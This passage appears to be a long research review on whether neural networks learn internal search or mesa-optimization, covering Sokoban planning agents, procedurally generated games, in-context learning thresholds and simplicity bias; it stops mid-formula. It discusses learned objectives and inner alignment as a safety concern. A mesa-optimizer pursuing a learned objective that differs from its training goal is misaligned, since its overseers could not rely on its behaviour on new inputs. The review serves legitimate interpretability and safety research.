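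A service that only plays chess or only plans delivery routes has a narrow task, but it still faces new positions or routes every day. To remove the incentive to search, developers would have to restrict the variety of cases within each task too, which would make many services much less useful. Even that might not be enough. Hubinger and colleagues thought that training on a single maze could produce a general maze-solver if there were strong pressure for short descriptions and the maze were so long and complicated that a search procedure took less space to describe than the list of turns.

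## What agents trained on procedurally generated games learned

Computer games are convenient for testing the diversity prediction because a program can make as many levels as a researcher wants. In procedural generation, programmers write rules for what a level may contain, and the program turns each random number, or seed, into a level that follows them. The same seed always gives the same level, so a researcher can train an agent on exactly 1,000 levels by reusing 1,000 seeds, then test it on levels made from other seeds. The generalization gap is the difference between an agent's results on its training levels and its results on new ones. A large gap means much of what the agent learned works only on the levels it trained on.

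The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In most of these studies, the board is a ten-by-ten grid with a wall around the edge, and the player has 120 moves to push four boxes onto four targets. The player sees the whole board and nothing happens by chance, so the difficulty is foreseeing which pushes will make the level unsolvable.

### The DRC agent

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced an agent called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, to test whether a general-purpose network could learn to plan without any components designed for planning. "Model-free" means that the agent has no simulator of the game to consult and is not trained to predict the next board. The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target, loses 1 for taking a box off, and receives a small penalty for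 every move.

The DRC's memory has the same shape as the board. Each layer stores several numbers for every square (32 in the networks that researchers later analyzed) and updates them with filters that cover the square and its eight neighbors. Information therefore spreads mostly from square to square, although the network also feeds a summary of the whole board into each update. A DRC(*D*, *N*) has *D* of these layers and runs them *N* times before every move. The DRC(3,3) thus performs nine layer updates in sequence before each move, and its memory carries over to the next move.

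No part of this design generates or compares plans, but the design suits board puzzles. A similar network with a flat memory solved 74% of new levels, compared with 99% for the DRC(3,3). Guez and colleagues also tested networks with some built-in planning structure.

| Network | Built-in planning structure | New levels solved after 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | None | 80% | 99% |
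| ResNet (a deep network without memory) | None | 14% | 96% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | None | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates possible futures with a learned model | 21% | 84% |
| Flat LSTM | None | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC (a relative of TreeQN) | Tree search | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Repeated updates of each position's value | 12% | 56% |

The DRC beat all three specialized designs, but so did two plain networks with no memory. A high score on these levels is therefore weak evidence of planning. Built-in structure helped on an easier task, finding a way across a large grid of obstacles. After a million steps, VIN solved 80% of those grids and the DRC solved 30%, but the DRC was slightly ahead after ten million.

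On the hardest Sokoban levels, a larger DRC solved 80% in less than 48 minutes. A conventional tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94%, but took 10 hours.

### Fewer levels, smaller networks

Guez and colleagues also trained the DRC(3,3) and the smaller DRC(1,1) on fixed sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 900,000 levels. The larger network had about 300,000 more weights and used about three times as much computation per move.

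With 10,000 training levels, the generalization gap was 6.5 percentage points for the larger network and 33.5 for the smaller one. The larger network generalized better at every number of levels, although one might expect it to memorize more and generalize less. Larger networks also generalized better in Boxworld, a game about opening boxes with colored keys in the right order, and when learning Sokoban by imitating an expert, even though both sizes made similar numbers of errors on small training sets in the imitation experiment.

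The networks trained on only 1,000 levels did poorly on those same levels. The toy model assumes the opposite, that fewer instances leave more tuning for each. Guez and colleagues suggest that the cause was exploration. A large set provides a natural progression from easy levels to harder ones. An agent with few levels may never solve some of them, so it has no solution to memorize for those levels.

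The researchers also tested the trained networks on levels with seven boxes instead of four, and performance fell by 3.5% for the larger network and 18.5% for the smaller one. In another test, they forced networks to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave them more computation before their first move. The DRCs then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, which an earlier DRC had failed ten times, while a simple LSTM did not improve.

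These results fit the diversity prediction, since more varied training produced networks that did better on new puzzles. They do not show that varied training produced more search, because better heuristics would also reduce the generalization gap.

### Plans inside the network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps. They guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, because what happens on one Sokoban square depends mainly on its neighbors. For each square, they used a linear probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never".

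The probes worked much better on the network's memory than on the raw board. Adding the eight neighboring squares to their input helped a great deal with the raw board but hardly at all with the memory. The network had apparently gathered the information it needed about the rest of the board and stored the result at the relevant square.

Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs as arrows, which formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive rounds of computation, some forward from a box and others backward from a target, with several growing at once. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet. In some levels the network first formed a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In others it changed which box would go to which target.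 Bush and colleagues took these revisions as evidence that the network evaluated its plans.

The researchers tested whether the routes affected the agent's behavior by editing them. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 more in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Normally the agent chose the short one. The researchers edited the network's memory to mark squares on the short route as "never" and the first step of the long route as planned. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of the walking levels and 56% to 81% of the pushing levels, depending on which layer they edited. Edits of similar size in random directions made it do so in at most 34%.

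Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, and found that extra thinking time reliably helped only once the probes could decode the plan well. They also report evidence of planning in a ResNet playing Sokoban and a DRC playing a version of Pac-Man, so the finding does not depend entirely on one architecture or one game.

In the 2024 Sokoban paper that distinguished a plan from a search, Taufeeque and colleagues studied a separately trained DRC(3,3) on much harder levels. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Editing the predicted direction of a box changed its movement as intended 49% of the time. Many failures came from pushes that would have trapped the box. The success rate rose to 82.5% when an edit counted as successful if any of the three other directions worked. When the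 researchers stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed that instead.

The researchers had much less success finding search. A probe for the value of each plan did not work. They also found no relation between how much thinking time the DRC needed on a level and how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. The network sometimes replaced one plan with another, but they found no sign that it held two plans at once or compared their values. From these negative results, they concluded with low confidence that the network did not search.

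### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) returned to the same network and read much of the mechanism directly from its weights. The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. In 59 of the channels, which the paper calls path channels, a high number at a square means a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction. For example, a high number at a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will move right.

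Clearing the memory in the 59 path channels before each update cut the network's success rate by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Clearing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the difference.

The network builds and uses a route in six stages, which overlap in practice:

1. Filters that respond to boxes and targets activate a few nearby squares in the path channels. These are the beginnings of routes that lead away from boxes and routes that lead into targets.
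2. Other filters extend each route, square by square. If "box right" is active at one square, a forward filter activates it at the next square to the right, while a backward filter activates it at the square to the left. Weaker filters pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which produces a turn. Because the straight filters are stronger, routes tend to turn only when they cannot continue.
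3. At walls and other obstacles, the network adds negative values that prevent a route from continuing. It does the same at targets, where the route should end.
4. If a route runs into an obstacle, the negative values spread back along it through the same extension filters. This erases the last few steps and allows another route to grow, much as a search program backtracks from a dead end.
5. When routes in different directions compete for the same square, each one's activity suppresses the other's. The stronger route survives.
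6. A further group of channels picks out the next move at the agent's own square and passes it to the part of the network that chooses the action.

Suppose a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or by going right and then down. Both routes are active in the first round of computation, and both grow from each end. Activity for "down" at the box's square is slightly stronger, so it suppresses "right". The extension filters then strengthen the rest of the route that starts with "down". When the researchers removed the connections that let the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

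Two boxes sometimes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network handles this with separate long-term and short-term channels. It keeps the second box's direction in a long-term channel, where it does not compete with the first box's direction, and moves it to a short-term channel after the first box has passed.

Taufeeque and colleagues found the extension filters and the competition between routes in four more networks trained from different random starting points. They also used the mechanism to predict how to improve the network. Multiplying the extension filters by 1.4 helped it maintain longer routes, and it then solved a 40-by-40 level, sixteen times the area of any board in training.

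### Whether this is search

The three papers agree that the DRC has a plan and that the plan controls its moves. Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of all three, so they are not fully independent, but they cover two separately trained networks and the four replications. The papers disagree about whether the DRC searches, partly because they require different evidence.

Bush and colleagues require an agent to form plans, evaluate them by their predicted consequences and act on them. They saw the agent replace blocked routes in its plans with workable ones and counted this as evaluation. But a network could repair a single plan this way without comparing it with another, so the 2024 paper looked for competing plans and a comparison of their values.

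The 2025 paper provides evidence of competing plans. In the example of the box with two routes, the network represents both routes at once, then eliminates one. The 2024 definition of search allows partial plans, so short pieces of a route count. It is still unclear whether the network selects a route because that route has the higher value.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that the numbers in the path channels work somewhat like a value function, an estimate of how much reward each action will lead to. Targets contribute positive numbers, obstacles contribute negative ones, and the network picks the action with the highest number. But the numbers do not fall as a route gets longer, even though the agent loses points for every move in training. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner, giving it a head start. Fixed biases in the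 weights break ties. The researchers exploited this head start to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

The lack of a length penalty does not seem a good reason to deny that the DRC is searching. Breadth-first search, a simple textbook algorithm, also finds the shortest route without scoring any route's length. It extends all routes at the same rate and stops when one reaches the goal. The DRC does something similar in parallel and adds a rough form of backtracking.

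The 2025 paper answers "in the affirmative" the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist, and identifies the path values as the learned objective. But the 2019 definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and it is debatable whether the DRC's criterion qualifies, because it is spread across filters that start routes at targets, stop them at walls and favor some directions over others. The account is also incomplete, because 21 of the 96 channels remain hard to interpret. There is good evidence that the network learned to search over routes, but weaker evidence that it is a mesa-optimizer in the full 2019 sense.

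### Other generated games

The DRC networks whose internals researchers examined had all trained on one large set of levels. Studies of other games have varied the number of levels much more thoroughly, but most did not examine the agents' internals.

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. They trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, of which each agent saw about two million. Every agent trained for the same number of steps. They repeated the experiment in CoinRun-Platforms, where several coins are scattered across a larger level, and in RandomMazes, where the agent sees only the part of the maze around it.

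| Game | Training levels | Result on training levels | Result on new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun (% solved) | 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| CoinRun (% solved) | 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| CoinRun (% solved) | Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 |
| CoinRun-Platforms (average score) | 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| CoinRun-Platforms (average score) | 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| CoinRun-Platforms (average score) | Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |
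| RandomMazes (% solved) | 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| RandomMazes (% solved) | 16,000 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| RandomMazes (% solved) | Unlimited | 98.8 | 99.4 |

In all three games, the gap disappears when the supply of levels is large enough. In CoinRun-Platforms, scores on the training levels fall as the set grows and then rise again. Plausibly, the agent can memorize 100 levels but not 1,600, and it needs a still larger set to learn skills that work on any level. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to the better range of levels in a larger set, and Guez and colleagues explain the poor results with 1,000 Sokoban levels in the same way.

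Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun results are good evidence that training on varied levels discourages memorization, but general skills need not involve search. An agent could do well in CoinRun by running right and jumping whenever an obstacle comes close. The study measured only performance, which doesn't show whether the agents searched.

OpenAI researchers later built Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated games described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The generator varies each level's layout, the images it uses, and when and where objects appear. The experiments again varied the diversity of the training levels and measured the agents' behavior. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalization gap.

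Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, came closer to connecting the diversity of training environments with what happens inside a network. They identified the parts of a CoinRun agent's visual system that respond to particular hazards. They then edited the network to make it blind to some of those hazards, and the edited agents failed at them, as expected. The researchers proposed that networks become easier to interpret as their training environments become more varied, and supported this by measuring how interpretability related to generalization. They measured interpretability by how clearly a network recognizes what is on the screen, which a network can do well without planning.

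*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that level diversity and network size can interact in Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent collects keys to open locks. The study shrank a standard network from 15 convolutional layers to five to make it easier to analyze. The small network learned the game only with an unlimited supply of levels, while the full-sized one could learn it from a limited set. The study therefore could not compare the internal workings of two competent small networks trained with different level diversity.

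Mazes seem a natural place to look for learned search, since an agent has to find a route. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network trained on 100,000 generated mazes with cheese always near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

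About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing their activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the agent's most likely move at a key junction in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Researchers could often direct the agent to a chosen location by raising one of 32,768 activations, although this worked less well than moving the cheese itself.

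This is more direct evidence of a represented goal than anyone has found in the DRC, because changing the goal redirects route-finding machinery that is otherwise unchanged. It is not evidence of search. One behavioral result suggests that the network relies partly on how close the cheese looks, since the straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict whether the agent would go there, even after accounting for path length. An agent that only compared route lengths would have no reason to respond to the distance through a wall. Mini and colleagues also examined over a dozen networks trained with the cheese in different regions and found mostly consistent behavior, but they did not vary the number of mazes.

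DeepMind's Adaptive Agent trained on a far wider range of tasks. Its environment, XLand, is a simulated three-dimensional world that generates the surroundings and rules of each game. The agent gets several tries to work out what an unfamiliar task requires. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares it with 100 people on 30 tasks. The people first practiced on 23 other tasks, then had one, two, three, five or eight tries at each test task. The DeepMind team also found that agents adapted better after training on richer tasks. They measured scores, and an improvement over several tries may reflect learning from mistakes as much as planning ahead.

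### Work from 2026

In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) applied Bush and colleagues' probes to Sokoban-playing networks with two and four layers. The four-layer network started each level with a more complete plan, but the two-layer network caught up within a few moves, and they played almost equally well. Because the networks differed in depth but trained on the same kind of generated levels, the comparison doesn't show how the kind of level affects planning.

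Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it formed internal plans. Without internet access, the research agents recovered on average 75.8% of the findings that Du and Chung had listed from the paper by Bush and colleagues. They did best at reading future moves from the network and worse at changing its behavior through edits, and they did not discover that it planned in both directions. This offers some support for the earlier work, but it is not a fully independent replication, because Chung is an author of both papers and the language models behind the research agents may have been trained on the original findings.

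No published study appears to have trained Sokoban agents on different numbers of levels and then compared the plans inside them. The materials for such a study exist. Guez and colleagues released their levels, and the 2025 work on path channels includes a way to label channels automatically in newly trained networks. The larger DRC was also still competent when trained on only 10,000 levels, so it could be compared with the version trained on 900,000.

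## How many training tasks it takes to learn a general procedure

In-context learning is a trained network's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. For example, a language model given a few English phrases with Italian translations can often translate the next one. Small transformers trained on artificial tasks can do this too, and they allow a cleaner test of the diversity prediction than games do. Researchers can set the exact number of training tasks. For simple tasks, they can also calculate the best possible answers for a method that relies on the training tasks and for one that handles any task, then see which the network's answers resemble.

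### Two ways to solve a regression problem

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression. Each task is defined by a hidden list of eight numbers, *w*. Each input *x* is also a list of eight numbers, and its output *y* is *w*·*x* plus random noise. The network reads a sequence of 16 input-output pairs that share one *w* and predicts each output from its input and the pairs before it.

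The researchers drew *M* tasks at random and trained the network only on those, with fresh inputs and noise every time. They then tested it on the training tasks and on new tasks from the same distribution, and compared its answers with those of two standard methods.

The first, which I will call the memorizing estimator, has a list of all *M* training tasks. It checks how well each one fits the examples and averages them, giving the best-fitting tasks the most weight:

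*ŵ* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is proportional to exp(−*E*ᵢ / 2σ²)

Here *E*ᵢ is the total squared error of task *i* on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. No method does better on the training tasks.

Ridge regression uses no list. It fits *w* directly to the examples, with a slight pull toward zero to allow for noise:

*ŵ* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + σ²*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*

The rows of *X* are the example inputs, *y* holds their outputs and *I* is the identity matrix. This is the best method for new tasks.

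A version in which each task is a single slope shows the difference. Suppose the network trains only on the slopes 1 and −1, and σ² is 0.25. It then sees examples at *x* = 1 and *x* = 2, which happen to contain no noise, and must predict the output at *x* = 3.

| True slope | Outputs at 1 and 2 | Correct output at 3 | Memorizing estimator | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a training task) | 1 and 2 | 3 | 3.00 | 2.86 |
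| 0.5 (a new task) | 0.5 and 1 | 1.5 | 3.00 | 1.43 |

On the new task, the slope 1 has a total squared error of 1.25 and the slope −1 has 11.25, so nearly all the weight goes to 1. More examples would not help, because the true slope, 0.5, is not on the list. With more examples, ridge regression would get steadily closer to 0.5.

### The threshold

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the memorizing estimator, doing very well on training tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks rose, its answers gradually approached those of ridge regression.

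To look for a sharper boundary, Raventós and colleagues trained the networks longer on the same tasks. The extra training strengthened memorization when there were up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, but from 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks on, it brought the answers closer to ridge regression, although one would expect more practice on the same tasks to strengthen memorization however many there were. The boundary was in the same place whether they doubled the number of training steps or the number of sequences in each step. The researchers infer that with unlimited training the change would be abrupt.

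A memorizing estimator with the same 32,768 training tasks still did much worse than ridge regression on new ones, so the tasks were too few to stand in for all possible tasks. The transformer generalized even though memorizing would have given it a lower training error.

Another possible explanation is that the networks above the threshold had not trained long enough to memorize. Raventós and colleagues checked this with a smaller transformer, whose threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Four times as much training did not move the threshold. Networks well below it first approached ridge regression and then turned back toward memorization, while networks above it kept approaching ridge regression until training ended. No finite run can rule out a later reversal.

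The threshold rose only moderately with input size, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks for inputs of eight numbers to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32. It also depended on the network's size and on a penalty for large weights, both of which are relevant to whether simplicity or capacity explains the threshold. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift from memorizing to generalizing in several versions of linear regression and in a task about drawing balls from urns.

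### A theory of the transition

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived a sharp transition mathematically. They studied a single simplified attention layer, which is easier to analyze than a full transformer. Their measure of memorization was the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. Let κ be the number of training tasks divided by *d*, the number of values in each input. When *d*, the training data and the number of examples in each sequence all become very large, the gap is:

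- (1 − κ)(1 + *c*ρ/(1 + ρ)) if κ is below 1
- 0 if κ is above 1

Here ρ is the variance of the noise and *c* reflects the amount of training data relative to sequence length. Without noise, the gap is 1 − κ, on a scale where always guessing zero gives an error of 1. If inputs have 100 values, 50 training tasks leave a gap of 0.5, 90 tasks leave 0.1, and 100 tasks close it. Fifty task vectors span at most half the dimensions of a 100-dimensional space, so training provides no information about the rest. The memorizing estimator, by contrast, needs a number of tasks that grows exponentially with *d*.

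Parts of the derivation are not rigorous, but simulations agree with it. The theory also fits what Raventós and colleagues found, that the threshold roughly doubles when the input size doubles. It explains the location of their threshold much less well, since 2¹⁴ tasks for eight input values is about 2,000 tasks per value instead of one. The two papers define the transition differently, and a full transformer is far more complicated than one simplified layer.

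### Variety is more than a count

The variety of the training tasks matters as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) treated each regression task as a direction in ten-dimensional space and trained transformers only on directions within a chosen angle of a fixed one. When that angle was below about 120°, the networks did well on new tasks inside the training region but failed outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, even on tasks pointing almost opposite to the fixed direction. With noisy outputs, the change came at about 135°.

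This is less extrapolation than it sounds, since about 94% of all directions in ten dimensions lie within 120° of any given one. But the memorizing approach would still have failed on the other 6%. Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 networks with different combinations of angle and number of tasks. Some did not generalize at all, some generalized only within the training region, and some generalized everywhere, so both the angle and the number of tasks mattered.

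More training tasks can even make results worse. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory of Lu and colleagues to cases where training and test tasks vary in different directions. Adding training tasks reduces the test error when the two sets match well, but can increase it when they match badly, plausibly because the network learns more precisely which directions matter in training, and these are wrong for the test. When there are few training tasks, concentrating them in fewer directions than the test tasks occupy can also help. The paper's measure of mismatch had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the test errors of a two-layer transformer.

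### What changes inside the network

Raventós and colleagues inferred the procedure from the network's answers. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, varied the number of tasks and also examined the mechanism inside the network. Their tasks were Markov chains, processes that move at random among a set of states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A two-layer transformer saw part of a sequence from a ten-state chain and had to predict the next state.

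To find the mechanism, the researchers replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the predictions changed. They found separate circuits for memorizing and generalizing. Once mature, the memorizing circuit combines information from the whole sequence to identify which training chain produced it, then uses that chain's stored probabilities. The generalizing circuit is an induction head. Its first attention layer adds a record of the previous state to each state. The second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and uses what followed them to predict the next state. If state A has led to B three times and to C once, the network predicts that B will follow A with a probability of roughly three quarters.

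Two thresholds in the number of training tasks separate the outcomes. Below the lower one, the network goes on to memorize the tasks. Between them, it abruptly learns the general procedure but eventually replaces it with memorization. The time before this replacement grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance to the upper threshold, so halving the distance makes the general procedure last about four times as long. Gibson and colleagues hypothesize that above the upper threshold it lasts indefinitely. They attribute the lower threshold to the relative speeds at which the memorizing and general circuits form, and the upper one to limits on what the network can store.

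The work on Sokoban has no comparison like this one, which shows that task diversity can change which algorithm a network learns. But an induction head only looks up and counts what happened earlier in the sequence, without generating options and scoring them. The result therefore supports the broader prediction that task diversity favors working out an answer from the case at hand, but it doesn't show that diversity favors search.

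### How far the toy model applies

The threshold resembles the one in the 2019 toy model when each additional bit of search takes the same amount of optimization to learn. In that case, the best network switches abruptly from no search to as much as possible, at a point that does not depend on the length of training. Raventós and colleagues likewise found that doubling the length of training did not change their threshold.

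The resemblance is only partial, because the toy model assumes that training finds the best available division of effort, whereas the regression networks above the threshold had a higher training error than memorizing would have given. Crossing the threshold also doesn't mean switching from heuristics to search. The memorizing estimator looks more like search than ridge regression does, because it scores every task on its list against the examples, while ridge regression can calculate its answer from a formula. If the networks work internally as their answers suggest, training on a greater variety of tasks could have moved them away from comparing candidates.

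### Gradient descent inside a transformer

There is another way to fit a regression, which is to start with a guess and improve it by gradient descent. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, argue that transformers can learn to do this internally. They trained networks to predict the next observation in artificial sequences. In the simplest kind, a fixed but hidden matrix turns each observation into the next. They proposed that the network builds a temporary model of the sequence, Φ, in its activations and adjusts it to reduce this loss:

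*L*(Φ) = ½ Σᵢ ‖*s*ᵢ₊₁ − Φ*s*ᵢ‖²

The sum runs over the observations so far, and the loss is small if Φ would have predicted each from the one before. The proposed mechanism has three stages:

1. The first attention layer copies each observation to the next position, so that each position holds an observation together with its predecessor. These pairs serve as a small training set.
2. Another attention layer compares the current observation with each earlier one and adds up what followed them, weighted by similarity. If Φ starts at zero, this sum is exactly the prediction that one step of gradient descent would give.
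3. Further layers improve on that prediction.

For example, in the sequence 8, 4, 2, each number is half the one before, so Φ should be 0.5. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.01, one gradient step gives Φ = 0.01 × (4×8 + 2×4) = 0.4, so the predicted next number is 0.8. Attention gets the same answer by weighting the outcomes: 0.01 × (4×(8×2) + 2×(4×2)) = 0.8. A second gradient step would raise Φ to 0.48 and the prediction to 0.96, close to the correct answer of 1.

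The evidence is strongest for the simplest networks. After training, a single layer of linear attention (a version without the usual normalization) had weights that closely matched the theoretical construction, and its error matched that of one gradient step. Deeper networks best matched a more elaborate method, which uses successive layers to transform the inputs so that a single gradient step lands near the best possible fit. A standard seven-layer transformer's error fell with sequence length almost exactly as this method's error did, although the researchers had tuned the method for its own performance, not to imitate the transformer. Linear probes also predicted the next observation better from later layers, as they would if the network improved its prediction gradually from layer to layer.

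*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) adds a proof that, under a condition on the data, a one-layer linear transformer learns to perform one step of gradient descent. A construction shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. The learned procedure recovers the true pattern only under a stricter condition. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes a related form of gradient descent for classification. For full transformers, however, Lu and colleagues see no clear consensus on the algorithm, even for linear regression. Goddard and colleagues cite an argument that it must also use the curvature of the loss, which plain gradient descent does not use.

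### Whether this is a mesa-optimizer

Von Oswald's earlier paper, *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, says that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers". The 2019 definition gives this some support, since Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimizer. A network that repeatedly adjusts Φ to reduce a loss is running a form of gradient descent, which it learned in training.

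A single step is a weak example, though, because it amounts to one weighted sum, and the network never tries one value of Φ and then a better one. The deeper networks are stronger examples because they improve the answer over several layers.

It is also doubtful that the objective is explicitly represented. The attention layer computes the right sum for squared error, but nothing in it represents squared error separately from the procedure for reducing it. To minimize absolute error instead, the network would need a different calculation, because the gradient would then depend on the direction of each error but not its size. In the maze example, an agent with an explicit objective could use the same route-finding procedure for a new target. If a fixed formula that reduces some quantity counted as an optimizer, many ordinary programs would too. This objection seems right to me, although there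 is no obvious point at which a network becomes flexible enough to qualify.

Even if the network qualifies as a mesa-optimizer, it optimizes a rule for making predictions. The safety concern was about mesa-optimizers that choose actions by their consequences, which this network doesn't do. It fits its rule to past observations, and influencing future ones wouldn't improve that fit.

One result from von Oswald and colleagues resembles the inner alignment problem on a small scale. They gave their sequence-trained networks regression problems written as alternating inputs and outputs. The networks improved with more examples, but their internal procedure still paired every item with the one after it, as had been correct in training. Half of these pairs no longer made sense, because the networks were treating each new input as the result of the previous output, and this made their answers worse.

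### Language models

These experiments used networks trained on artificial data, which often contained only the kind of task used in the test. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argued in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that language models, which learn from ordinary text, also perform gradient descent implicitly. They based this on a mathematical similarity between attention and gradient descent. They also found that learning from examples in the prompt resembled fine-tuning, which means training the model's weights further on the same examples.

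Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, found important differences between in-context learning and gradient descent in the language model LLaMA-7B. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order doesn't matter, but rearranging the examples in a prompt changed the model's output considerably. The model's most likely next words also differed more between prompting and fine-tuning than between prompts with two orderings of the same examples. On a news-classification task, fine-tuning on eight examples gave only 42% accuracy, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%.

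These results count against the claim that prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence against gradient descent on some smaller model inside the network, because Shen and colleagues could test only a few guesses about where that model might be. *From Words to Numbers* (2024), which tests GPT-4 and Claude 3 on regression from examples in the prompt, still describes the role of gradient descent in pretrained models as a matter of debate.

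The threshold is also hard to apply to language models. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks, so nobody can yet count how many tasks a language model has trained on.

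## Whether pressure for simplicity favors search

Training's bias toward simple solutions gave Hubinger and colleagues a second reason, besides varied tasks, to expect learned search. If they were right about this second reason, a network could learn to search even when its training has almost no variety.

### The argument and the single maze

The argument needs three premises:

1. Among functions that fit the training data about equally well, training prefers those with short descriptions.
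2. A search procedure has a shorter description than the policy it produces.
3. Training can arrive at that procedure by small improvements.

Hubinger and colleagues expected pressure for simplicity to favor search most when the details of a task vary but its general structure stays the same, as in chess. A classifier trained on random labels is the opposite case, because there is no pattern to compress and the network has to store every answer.

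Their main example is a network that sees a maze and must output a path through it, but trains on only one maze. Suppose the route passes 500 junctions, each with two ways to go, and the turns follow no pattern. Storing the route then takes 500 bits. If a program that finds a path through any maze takes 2,000 bits, about 250 characters of text, storing the route takes fewer bits. The route and the program are the same length at 2,000 junctions, and at 10,000 the program is only a fifth as long as the route. With a strong enough preference for short descriptions, training on that one maze would produce a network that can solve any maze.

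Adding mazes has the same effect as lengthening one. Storing five 500-junction mazes takes 2,500 bits in total, which is already more than the program takes. The prediction about simplicity therefore partly overlaps with the one about diversity.

The example leaves out a third option, the rule "keep your left hand on the wall." Without comparing routes, this rule gets through any maze whose walls are all connected, and it is probably shorter than a path-finding program. It would do badly if training also rewarded short paths, because it goes all the way down dead ends and back. Pressure for short descriptions thus favors general procedures, and it favors search only if nothing shorter works as well.

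### Evidence that networks prefer simple functions

Some of the preference for simple functions exists before training begins. According to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), Valle-Pérez and colleagues showed that the mapping from a network's weights to the function it computes is biased toward low complexity. Randomly chosen weights are therefore more likely to produce a simple function than a complicated one.

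Whether pressure for simplicity favors search depends on what "simple" means. The length of a description depends on the language, and *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that any method of prediction favors simplicity under some measure of description length. It also discusses a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues, who measured simplicity with Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens data by finding repeated passages. They used it as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, which no general method can calculate.

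Lempel-Ziv compressibility is a poor measure of how short a search program is. A short program can generate the digits of pi, but Lempel-Ziv compression finds almost no repetition in them. The paths that a maze-solver outputs for thousands of different mazes would look similarly irregular. Evidence that networks prefer functions with repetitive outputs therefore doesn't show that they prefer short search programs.

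Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, studied how the preference changes with the amount of data. They treat training as an attempt to minimize a total cost:

total cost = *L* + *nD*

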